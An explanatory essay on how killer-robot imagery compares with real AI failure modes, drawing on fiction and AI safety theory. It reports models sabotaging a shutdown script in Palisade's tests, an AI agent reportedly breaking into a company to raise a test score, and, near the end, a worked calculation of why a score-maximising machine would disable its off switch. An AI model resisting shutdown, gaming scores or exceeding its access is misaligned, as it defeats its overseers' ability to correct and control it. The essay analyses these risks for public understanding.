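# Does killer-robot imagery mislead the public about how AI fails?

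## What is the complaint about killer-robot imagery?

Killer-robot imagery consists of pictures, films and phrases that present dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a hostile machine, usually in human shape. The best-known example is the Terminator, the metal assassin of the film series that began in 1984. The term also covers headlines about robot uprisings and characters without bodies, such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). For more than a decade, AI researchers, journalists and people who study the media have complained that such imagery gives the public a false idea of how AI does harm. They object to different false ideas, and several of them disagree about how dangerous AI is.

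Hot Air's *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023) is typical of what critics of killer-robot imagery object to. The article, on an American commentary site, was about the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine. Such a chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which word comes next. The picture at the top came from the video game *Terminator Salvation*. In the world of those films and games, a military computer network becomes aware of itself, turns on the human race and hunts the survivors with armed robots. A reader who recognises the picture is therefore led to imagine a machine that has a body, becomes self-aware, hates people and revolts against them. The article, however, described only conversations, in which the chatbot tried to seduce one user, sent angry replies to another and was harsh to an Associated Press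 reporter during an hours-long exchange. None of this required a body, and angry sentences are weak evidence of anger when they come from a program that imitates human writing. The commentator's own words also suggested emotion, though, by comparing the chatbot to a Twitter user having a breakdown.

Words can do this without a robot picture. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a firm that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave several language models a series of basic maths problems, warned them that the machine might shut down before they had finished, and instructed them to let that happen. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reported that, in 100 runs of each model, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 7 times, codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once, and that the models then carried on with the maths. The Independent's *AI revolt* covered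 the same tests with a picture from Better Images of AI, a project that supplies alternatives to robot pictures. The word "revolt" implies a motive, but Palisade had recorded only the sabotage of a script. Palisade guessed that training had rewarded the models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

### How AI goes wrong

Killer-robot imagery might mislead the public about failure modes, the particular ways in which an AI system, or people's use of it, can go wrong. Several failure modes involve goals, but a machine can have a goal without wanting anything in the human sense. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses the standard example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile's behaviour is easiest to explain by saying that it has the goal of hitting a target, and it threatens whoever it is chasing whether or not it feels a sense of purpose.

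A system has a misspecified goal when the objective it was given or learned differs from what its makers wanted. In Futurism's *What is AI?*, a passenger tells an obedient car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it does, with helicopters in pursuit and the passenger covered in vomit. The fault there is in the passenger's instruction. A misspecified goal can also arise in training, when a system learns to pursue something that was merely correlated with success. Palisade guesses that this happened with o3.

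An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with another goal. A courier who cares only about delivering parcels will still refuse to hand over the keys to the van. For a machine, the usual examples are staying switched on and gaining resources, since it can't finish most tasks if someone switches it off. Futurism describes a hypothetical highly intelligent system that runs a geoengineering project and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat. The system need not fear death to do this. The Palisade result fits this description too, but we can't tell from seven runs in a hundred whether o3 was protecting its unfinished maths or repeating a habit learned in training.

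Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how success is measured, instead of doing the intended task. A pupil who gets hold of the answer key can come top of the class without learning anything. AI developers score their systems constantly, during training and in tests, so the systems often have opportunities to do this. According to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, looking for data that might improve its score on a hacking test.

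Harm from indifference happens without ill will, because the victims' interests play no part in the goal pursued. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam.

Other failure modes have little to do with a machine's goals. Structural risk is harm that arises from many actors' incentives and their dependence on AI, with no single culprit or malfunction. For example, every firm in a town might stop hiring trainees because its rivals have handed the junior work to software. Each decision would be sensible and all the software would work, but some years later nobody in the town would know the trade. The World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* (2015) raises two worries of this kind, mass unemployment and a widening gap between those who own robots and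 those who do not.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money. Even a tabloid article, the Daily Star's *HUMANS ARE EVIL NOT AI* (2023), reported an expert's warning that malicious people could do more damage than rogue robots.

Another kind of failure is ordinary error, in which the system is simply wrong. A patient asks a chatbot which alternative clinics can cure cancer and gets a fluent answer with footnotes that don't lead to real sources. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* described a study in the journal BMJ Open in which researchers put 50 health questions to each of five popular chatbots. Two experts rated the answers and found nearly 20 per cent of them highly problematic. The rate was 32 per cent for open-ended questions, the kind people mostly ask, and 7 per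 cent for closed ones. The researchers worded their questions to draw out bad answers and used the free versions available in February 2025, so these rates probably overstate how often a patient asking a neutrally worded question would get such answers today.

### Who complains, and why

Some critics think an AI takeover is a fantasy that killer-robot imagery inflates. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, said the robots are not coming for us because "there is no 'they'". In *AI's PR Problem* (2017), he argued that machines have taken over skilled work since the Jacquard loom without aspiring to anything. He thought the press made separate achievements look like the growth of a single mind, though the program that won at Go was not developed from the one that had won at chess. He also argued that because the field has no agreed theory for measuring progress,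 anyone can characterise it as they like, and reports about killer robots go largely unchallenged. He proposed a duller name for the field, "anthropic computing".

Kaplan's picture of AI as a grab bag of unrelated tools fits less well than it did in 2017, because a single language model now writes code, answers medical questions and solves maths problems. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have made a fuller case, based on evolution, for the claim that machines have no ambitions. Those who fear a takeover disagree with Kaplan on this point. They reply that a machine could take over without ambition or sentience, as long as it had a goal in the sense that a missile has one.

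People in this second camp dislike the imagery just as much, because it makes what they regard as a serious danger look silly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, described the typical article as having a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of the robots above an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute said many AI researchers rightly roll their eyes at this scene, which combines three misconceptions. The first is that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, but a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The second is that the danger comes from malevolence, when the worry is a very competent system with the wrong goals. The third is that AI needs a robot body to do harm, when a system much cleverer than people could do it through an internet connection, by outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders or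 paying people to act for it. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong added in *AI risk summary published in "The Conversation"* that the Terminator has strength, armour and implacability but lacks the one trait that matters, extreme intelligence.

In 2015 the institute published an open letter on building safety measures into AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and criticized CNET and the BBC for reporting it as something close to horror. The institute thought such coverage also distorts the argument among experts, because two people who know each other's views only from media quotes will believe they disagree more than they do. But people who fear an AI takeover disagree about the films. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, told CBS News that the development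 of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, according to the network's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

The remaining group, critics of the industry, complains that robot imagery hides the harm AI does now and the people responsible for it. Jenn Chubb and Raziye Buse Çetin, advisers to Better Images of AI, made this case on a London School of Economics blog after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. They wrote that pictures in the coverage most often showed the Terminator. They argued that images of sentient robots mask the accountability of the humans who develop the technology and draw attention away from its present effects on society and the environment. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, had a similar objection to the talk about sentience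 itself, which she said takes the pressure off big technology companies, according to Tech Newsday's *Experts Reject Google Engineer's Claim That AI Is Sentient* (2022). The same reasoning is also an argument against sober warnings of AI takeover, which the second camp wants people to hear.

Words can hide human involvement in AI, just as pictures can. In 2020 the Guardian published an essay by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, under a headline saying that a robot had written the entire article. As The Next Web pointed out in *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), an editor's note below the essay showed that people had helped a good deal.

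The complainants all dislike the pictures, but the pictures appear even on their own articles. Luke Muehlhauser was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of AI takeover, when he wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), and his article appeared with a picture of a humanoid robot's hand at a switchboard. Just over a year later, the same website ran the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (2016) with a photograph of a humanoid robot on a Japanese assembly line. Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explained in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that writers seldom choose the final picture, the people who do are on deadline, and stock libraries offer them little besides blue brains and cyborgs. She compared putting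 a robot on a story about language models to putting a pear on a story about apples. The comparison is a little less accurate now that engineers are putting such models into robots, as Scientific American described in *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, but it still holds for most stories about chatbots.

Neither photograph shows a killer robot. A picture of a robot working beside factory staff may give readers wrong ideas about what AI is, but it does not suggest murder. People who complain about AI pictures often don't distinguish humanoid robots from hostile ones.

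### Four claims in one

The statement that killer-robot imagery misleads the public contains at least four claims, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

One complaint is that killer-robot imagery shows AI failing through malice, awakening and revolt, when the real causes are misspecified goals, indifference, negligence or slow social change. Testing this means comparing the stories with recorded AI failures. The complaint may be only partly right, since a film can get a machine's motive wrong but its behaviour right.

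Another complaint is that the imagery dominates coverage. Chubb and Çetin say that white humanoids, glowing brains and science fiction dominate the available pictures of AI. When chatbots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted complaints about the tasks people gave them, the Daily Star's *TERMIHATERS* (2026) reported mounting fears of "real-life Terminators". But three years earlier the same newspaper had blamed evil humans, and examples are easy to find for either side. Settling the matter takes content analysis, which counts what appears in a sample of media items using fixed coding rules. The rules must treat humanoid and hostile as separate categories.

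The complaint also assumes that the images people see shape their beliefs. Mustaklem suggested only that robot pictures may confuse readers, and that caution is justified until somebody compares people who saw the pictures with similar people who did not. A survey showing that fans of the *Terminator* films worry more about AI would not show that the films caused the worry, because worried people may seek out such films. The critics also expect different effects. If Kaplan is right, the imagery should leave people too frightened of AI, whereas the Future of Life Institute has reason to expect people to scoff, and Chubb and Çetin expect people to overlook the companies.

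The final claim is that these beliefs lead voters, governments, investors or users to make worse decisions. Kaplan mentioned a European Parliament committee's call for a register of intelligent robots as a sign of AI's image problem, along with the influence of the campaign against autonomous weapons on the United Nations and the Pentagon. He did not show that films had caused either, and people can favour limits on autonomous weapons for reasons that have nothing to do with films.

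Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Killer-robot imagery can be wrong about why AI fails but also be rare. It can be common but have no effect on beliefs, if readers see a white android only as a symbol for AI. It might also change beliefs without changing decisions, because few people ever have to make decisions about AI, or because those who do decide based on cost and convenience. And a false belief can sometimes support a sound decision. Someone who expects a Terminator will probably demand an off switch that works, as would someone who had watched o3 sabotage its shutdown script while working on basic maths problems.

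## What does the robot rebellion story say causes the danger?

Critics who say that killer-robot imagery shows the wrong causes usually have in mind a plot in which people build machines to serve them, the machines become aware of how people treat them, and they revolt. The plot is about as old as the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour and reached English through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The English stage version, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, came out in 1923. The play's robots do become aware and kill everyone, but their awareness is only one of several causes of the revolt.

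### What goes wrong in *R.U.R.*

Rossum's robots are made not of metal but of artificial flesh, which the factory mixes in kneading troughs, and nerves, which it weaves in a spinning mill. They are so lifelike that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the manager's robot typist for a young woman. The engineer who designed them wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out whatever made people expensive, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano. When the play opens, a robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Busman, the business manager, says that factories must buy robots or fail. Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will lose his job. Domin, the general manager, agrees, but he expects the robots to make everything almost free and end poverty.

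In Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., Helena represents the Humanity League, which wants to liberate the robots and pay them wages. The managers laugh, because the robots have no wishes and nothing to spend wages on. Now and then a robot throws down its work, stands still and gnashes its teeth. Helena thinks this is a sign of a soul, but the company treats it as a mechanical fault and sends the robot to the stamping mill. Dr Gall, who runs the experiments, is giving the robots nerves that feel pain. He doesn't mean to be cruel. Robots that feel nothing break their fingers in the machinery, and pain will stop them damaging themselves.

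By the second act, ten years later, robots have already killed a great many people, much of it on human orders. American workmen smashed the robots that had replaced them, and people gave the robots guns to use against the workmen. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. Helena reads in a newspaper that they have killed over 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Women have also stopped having children, which Gall connects with people having become superfluous. The universities want the company to make fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, and armies and manufacturers keep ordering more.

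The robots change because Helena asked Gall to give them souls. Gall said he could alter only their bodies, and for three years he has secretly changed what he calls the "irritability" of a few hundred of them. Helena hoped that robots more like people would understand people and be unable to hate them. One of the altered robots, Radius, has a better brain than the others and a post in the library, where Helena wanted him to read everything and prove that robots were people's equals. He smashes some statues and refuses to work, complaining that humans are weaker and less skilful than robots and yet give the orders. Better treatment would not satisfy him, because he wants to be "master over people".

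The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite and orders them to kill every human being but save the factories, railways, mines and raw materials. They must then go back to their jobs, because "Work must not be stopped." They spare only Alquist, since he works with his hands as they do. A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal and run out of room for their products, which nobody is left to use. They can't make any more robots, because Helena burned the formula before the attack. Asked why they killed everyone, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who would be human, and adds, "Read history." In the last scene two humanised robots, Primus and a second Helena, each offer to die in place of the other, and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve.

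While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames himself for altering some of the robots. Busman replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, so the change is insignificant and the problem is the sheer number of robots. He adds that demand determines output, not the managers. Alquist blames profit and progress. Each has a point. Without Gall's experiment the robots would probably have had no leaders, and without mass production and the arms trade the leaders would have had no army. Much of what Busman and Alquist describe is structural risk, since each customer had a good reason to buy.

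Čapek's Czech *R.U.R.* has the subtitle "collective drama", which suits the play better than the English version's "fantastic melodrama". George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, and Čapek thought such critics paid too much attention to one of his devices, the robots. He replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

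### The plot after Čapek

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of robots that turned on their makers. He called the fear of such machines the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. In his story "Robbie", a mother distrusts her daughter's robot nursemaid and gets rid of it, but the robot later saves the girl's life. Asimov thought of robots as products and expected engineers to build safeguards into them, as cutlers put handles on knives. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

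Many of Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about what goes wrong even when robots have built-in safety rules. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. Near the selenium, that drive balances the weakly worded order, and the robot runs in circles while the men's protection against the heat fails. The trouble comes from how the makers weighted the robot's rules and how the men worded the order, not from any grievance the robot has.

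Asimov eventually wrote about a robot with a grievance. In "Robot Dreams" (1986), a robot says it dreamed of robots worn out by toil and of a man who demanded their freedom, and that it was the man. It makes this demand only in the dream, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin immediately shoots and destroys it.

The replicants in *Blade Runner* (1982) have no such safeguards. They are artificial people who do slave labour in space, and their grievance is that they live for only four years. Their designers expected them to develop emotions after a few years and shortened their lives as a precaution. Roy Batty, the leader of a group that escapes to Earth, asks the head of the company for more life and kills him when he learns that he can't have it. The replicants' feelings grow with experience rather than in a single moment of awakening.

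The Matrix films take place long after the revolt, when machines have imprisoned mankind in a simulation and use human bodies for power. In the first film (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus admits that nobody knows which side struck first. In the companion film *The Animatrix* (2003), robots develop a will of their own and people mistreat them. A household robot kills the owner who means to scrap it, and explains in court that it did not want to die. People then destroy robots in great numbers. The survivors found a state and sell goods so cheaply that other nations blockade it and later bomb it.

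HBO's *Westworld*, which began in 2016, is set in a theme park where paying guests rape and murder lifelike robots called hosts. The staff wipe the hosts' memories after each visit. Ford, who runs the park, gives the hosts small gestures that draw on old memories, and some of them begin to remember what guests have done to them. His dead partner had believed that suffering would make the hosts conscious. At the end of the first season, the host Dolores shoots Ford and opens fire on the guests, in a massacre that Ford planned. In Michael Crichton's 1973 film, on which the series is based, the robots instead kill guests because of a breakdown that spreads through the park like a disease.

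### Resentment or a misspecified goal

In most robot rebellion stories, machines become dangerous because they suffer, feel wronged and revolt. Many AI safety researchers instead fear a machine with a misspecified goal, which could cause harm without suffering or feeling wronged.

| | Resentment model | Misspecified-goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Capacity to suffer: the machine can feel pain or humiliation | Objective: the machine pursues something other than what its makers wanted |
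| Step 2 | Mistreatment: people exploit or hurt it | Optimisation: it finds more and more effective ways to get that thing |
| Step 3 | Awareness: it realises that people have wronged it | Obstacle: people, or their attempts to correct it, stand in the way |
| Step 4 | Revolt: it attacks them | Harm: it gets round them or removes them |
| Remedy | Kinder treatment, or machines that cannot feel | Better specification, testing, and limits on what the machine can do |

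Suppose a hospital uses a program to reduce the average wait for surgery. The program lowers the average by removing patients who need long, complicated operations from the list. When clerks put them back, the average rises, and the program locks the clerks out of the system. Patients die even though the program isn't hostile to them, and treating the program better would not prevent those deaths. The hospital needs a better measure, a trial that shows what happens to the hardest cases, and a rule that the program may not change anyone's access.

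Applying the wrong remedy could do harm. A company that believes in the resentment model might focus on treating its software well and neglect to check the objective. Under that model, tests and limits can themselves be the mistreatment that provokes rebellion. Gall tests Radius by telling him he is about to die in the stamping mill, then listening to his heart. In *Blade Runner*, the short lifespan is a safety limit, and it is the reason Batty kills the man who imposed it.

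The two explanations also differ on who is in danger. A resentful machine has reason to spare people who were kind to it, or people like itself, as the robots in *R.U.R.* spare Alquist. A machine with a misspecified goal endangers anyone in its way, including people who treated it well. For example, o3 sabotaged its shutdown script without anyone having mistreated it.

Čapek's robots act both from resentment and from the objective they were built with. Gall gave them pain nerves and irritability, and Radius hates his masters, so resentment explains why they kill. It does not explain why they go on digging coal after the revolt, when no customers are left. They do that because young Rossum designed them to work and left out everything that makes work worth doing.

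### Slaves, workers and children

People often defend these stories by saying they were never forecasts. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, made this case in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet. She wrote that films about robots "are about us". She argued that the humanoid robot stands in for people whom society discriminates against, and that the audience's attitude to it is a test of their humanity. She read *Ex Machina*, a film about the android Ava, as a story of emancipation. She also traced robot stories to the old wish to create an artificial being and the fear that it will destroy its creator, which she found in *Frankenstein* and the Jewish legend of the Golem.

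The stories support her. In *Blade Runner*, Batty tells the policeman hunting him that to live in fear is to be a slave, and the head of the company greets him as the prodigal son, so one character stands for both slaves and children. Shelley's creature turns violent only after its maker has abandoned it, which is a parent's failure. In *R.U.R.*, the robots' manifesto sounds like a call to class war, and the managers plan to make robots of different nationalities and teach them to hate one another so that they never unite again.

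Metaphors of this kind also cover machines that nobody has mistreated. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, read Skynet and the machine ruler of the Matrix films as metaphors for totalitarian and exploitative systems in which opposition is impossible. She pointed out that the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* replaced the book's human rulers with an AI. She suspected that a film of Kafka's *The Trial* made today would also turn the faceless court into an AI.

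Hermann thinks the stories can still do harm. She argued in 2018 that a fictional AI has to become almighty or magical to carry such meanings, and that people who take it literally overlook real problems, such as police software that learns from biased records. Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), goes further and blames literal readings of fiction, including the AI industry's, for damaging the world.

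The defence is convincing about what the writers meant, but it does less to answer the complaint that the imagery shows the wrong causes, because a metaphor for slavery needs a slave who can suffer. The better a robot works as a metaphor for an oppressed person, the less it resembles the hospital's program. The defence also fits the stories much better than the pictures. Someone who watches all of *Blade Runner* will probably feel that Batty has been wronged, but a photograph of a robot with red eyes above a news article shows the threat without whatever people did to provoke it.

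### Conflict without resentment

Machines might also fight people because of how people treat them, even if the machines don't suffer or feel wronged. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, reach this conclusion by analyzing incentives. They consider AI systems that have goals somewhat different from ours, can reason strategically, and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Like the Future of Life Institute, they say such a system need not be conscious or malevolent.

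Under present law, the system would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer would want to shut it down or reprogram it. The system would then have a reason to resist, because resisting would help it pursue its current goals. Its resistance would give people a reason to try harder, perhaps with the government's help. Each side would do best to strike first and decisively, even though a fight would badly harm both.

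Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1 to each. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and the victim gets 0. Attacking therefore gives a side 4 instead of 3 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. So both sides attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein think this problem would probably remain even if AIs had a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, the sort of protection that people worried about AI suffering propose. They argue that people could not credibly promise to honour the right as AIs became more powerful, and that humans would lose whatever AIs gained from it. Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help either, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

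Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But AIs and people could make billions of small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, and each would make peace more valuable. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace in the invented numbers, staying peaceful with a peaceful opponent brings 5 and attacking brings 4. War is still the best reply to an expected attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are no panacea.

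In *R.U.R.*, the humans and the robots each have something the other needs. When the robots surround the house, Busman wants to offer them the formula for making robots in exchange for safe passage. But he also suggests shelling the factory once the humans are safely aboard ship, the kind of cheating that makes promises between enemies worthless. Domin rejects the idea, and then they discover that Helena has burned the formula. A year later, the robots offer Alquist the whole earth for it, after killing everyone who might have worked it out again. In *The Animatrix*, the robot state does try to live by trade, and its human competitors respond with a blockade.

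Salib and Goldstein's argument supports an important part of the old plot, the idea that the way people treat machines, including the law that makes them property, could help to cause a conflict. It doesn't support the suffering, the awakening or the revenge. The trouble would start when a system had goals that conflicted with people's and enough power to defend them, whether or not it was self-aware, and a polite owner would be in as much danger as a cruel one. The conflict would also begin with a goal that the system's makers didn't want, so better specification and testing would still be the first remedy. In effect, Salib and Goldstein add a step to the misspecified-goal model, in which the people in the machine's way fight back.

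One weakness of their remedy is that a system with the wrong goal would try to acquire property and computing power anyway. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system that can trade and own things would have something to lose, so it could be deterred. That depends on people having something worth buying. They expect that people will for longer than many suppose, because even an AI that was better than us at everything might save its time for its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. But a machine could find human labour useful and still gain more by taking the land and electricity that humans use. If trade adds only half a point to the value of peace in the invented numbers, attacking a peaceful opponent still has the higher payoff, 4 against 3.5.

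## What do HAL 9000, Skynet and Ava want?

HAL 9000, Skynet and Ava are better known today than Čapek's robots, and critics of killer-robot imagery often have one of them in mind. If the imagery shows the wrong causes, we would expect these three to turn on people because they have become conscious or hate us. All three seem to be conscious, but only Ava speaks of hating anyone, and she also has a practical reason for what she does.

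### HAL 9000

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL runs a spaceship that is taking five astronauts to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. He reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The two men who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with it, and a computer of the same model on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL attributes the disagreement to human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod where he can't hear them and agree to disconnect him if he proves wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

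He then kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off life support to the three sleeping men, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. In dialogue reproduced on a University of Illinois course page, he explains that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it" and that he knows about the plan to disconnect him. By his own account, HAL wants to stay on because the mission needs him.

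The film leaves it unclear whether HAL wants to survive for its own sake or only to complete the mission. When Bowman disconnects him, HAL pleads and says he is afraid, which sounds like a wish to live for its own sake, but a machine that cared only about the mission might say the same thing if it expected pity to stop Bowman. HAL's mistaken report about the antenna comes before anyone has thought of disconnecting him, so that threat can't have started the trouble. Stanley Kubrick, the director, told the interviewer Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because he couldn't accept evidence that he was fallible.

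Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel of *2001* alongside the screenplay, and it gives clear explanations that the film omits, as Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001* notes. In the novel, HAL's makers designed him to report information accurately, but the mission's planners then ordered him to hide its real purpose from Bowman and Poole. Unable to do both, HAL begins to make mistakes and tries to break the radio link through which people on Earth monitor his performance. Because he has never slept, he believes that being disconnected means dying. Clarke writes that HAL acts "without rancor". HAL also has orders to continue the mission alone if the crew cannot.

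The sequel, *2010*, which Clarke published in 1982 and Peter Hyams filmed two years later, repeats this diagnosis. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, blames the officials who made him lie. Near the end, the people on a second ship can escape only if HAL fires his ship's engines and stays behind, probably to be destroyed. Chandra tells him the truth and HAL agrees, so in this story, at least, he doesn't put his own survival first.

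Kubrick's film doesn't include Clarke's explanation, but viewers can work out the conflict from a recorded briefing that plays after Bowman disconnects HAL. It reveals that HAL was the only one awake on the ship who knew the mission's purpose. An early draft in Kubrick's archive, reproduced in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, had a second HAL who tells Bowman to go ahead because the first has become "dangerously unreliable". If that scene had stayed in, it would have been harder to remember *2001* as a story of machines against people.

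### Skynet

Skynet never appears as a character in the first two *Terminator* films, so viewers learn about it from what the characters say. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that people trusted a new defence computer to run everything. He says it "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese is repeating what others have told him, and begins with "they say".

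In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator explains Skynet's attack. The government hands strategic defence over to Skynet, which learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 one August morning. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet launches its missiles at Russia. John Connor, the boy the Terminator is protecting, asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends. The Terminator answers that the Russian counterattack will kill Skynet's enemies in America.

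In both accounts, Skynet goes to war because it is threatened, and neither mentions hatred. It has nothing against the Russians and attacks them only to use their retaliation as a weapon. The Terminator's brain can learn, but in the longer cut of *Terminator 2*, Skynet switches this ability off before sending a machine out alone. It doesn't want its soldiers to think too much, which is the same worry its operators had about Skynet.

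Skynet's reason for wanting to survive is less clear. Its makers built it to defend the United States, but the films don't show whether it still has that aim in some distorted form. A defence computer might learn to classify anyone able to shut it down as an enemy, since it can't defend anything while it is off. That would be a misspecified goal, and it fits Reese's remark about people on both sides. Or Skynet may want to exist for its own sake. The evidence in the first two films supports either reading.

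### Ava

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, who owns a search engine company, has built an android called Ava and keeps her locked in an apartment. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week deciding whether she is conscious. Ava flirts with Caleb, tells him that Nathan is a liar, and causes power cuts so that they can talk without Nathan listening. She asks what will happen if she fails the test, and why anyone should be able to switch her off when nobody can do that to Caleb. Nathan does intend to replace her, and tells Caleb that he will download her mind and add new routines, erasing her memories in the process.

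Caleb decides to help her escape. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* transcribes the scene in which Nathan then reveals what he was really testing. Ava was "a rat in a maze", and Caleb was her only way out. Nathan had used Caleb's search history to pick a decent young man with no family or girlfriend, and wanted to see whether Ava would use imagination, sexuality and empathy to get him to help her. But Caleb has already changed the locks, and Ava gets out. She and another android, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava asks Caleb to stay where he is, then leaves him locked in the building, ignoring his pleas.

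Ava's behaviour makes sense as instrumental planning. She tells Caleb that she would like to visit a busy traffic intersection and watch people, which she can't do if she stays locked in a room or Nathan erases her. Almost anything else she might want would also require getting out. In footage that Caleb finds, one of Nathan's earlier androids keeps asking Nathan why he won't let her out.

But Ava also fits the resentment model better than HAL or Skynet does. Nathan has imprisoned her, and when he visits her room she asks him whether it is strange to have made something that hates him. Garland sympathised with her. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, the interviewer asked him whether the film shows that we could not control AIs, and he replied that people should not try to control sentient ones, because they would have rights. But resentment is a poor explanation for her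 leaving Caleb behind, since he has done nothing to her except help. Ava doesn't say whether she leaves him because he is no longer useful or because he knows what she is and is therefore a danger to her.

### How a machine comes to resist the off switch

The theory that explains this kind of behaviour began with the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), who argued that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Otherwise, it would resist people who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

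The robot doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. It chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most good chess, and it knows that it will play no chess while it is off. It also knows of some action, such as blocking the way to the plug, that makes it less likely to be off. So it blocks the way, unless doing so would lose more chess than it saves. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the idea to his friends, but that adults have stood up at his lectures and shouted about it.

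The chess robot would resist a change to its goal for the same reason. If it also valued checkers, it would play less chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, allows for exceptions, because a system that was about to be shut down or had become very poor might accept a changed goal as the lesser evil. Ava's situation is similar to the chess robot's, since Nathan plans to rewrite her mind and keep her body running.

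The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about chess. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things, such as staying switched on, are useful for most purposes.

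Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it disables the switch, which loses it 1 point, it is sure to finish and scores 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

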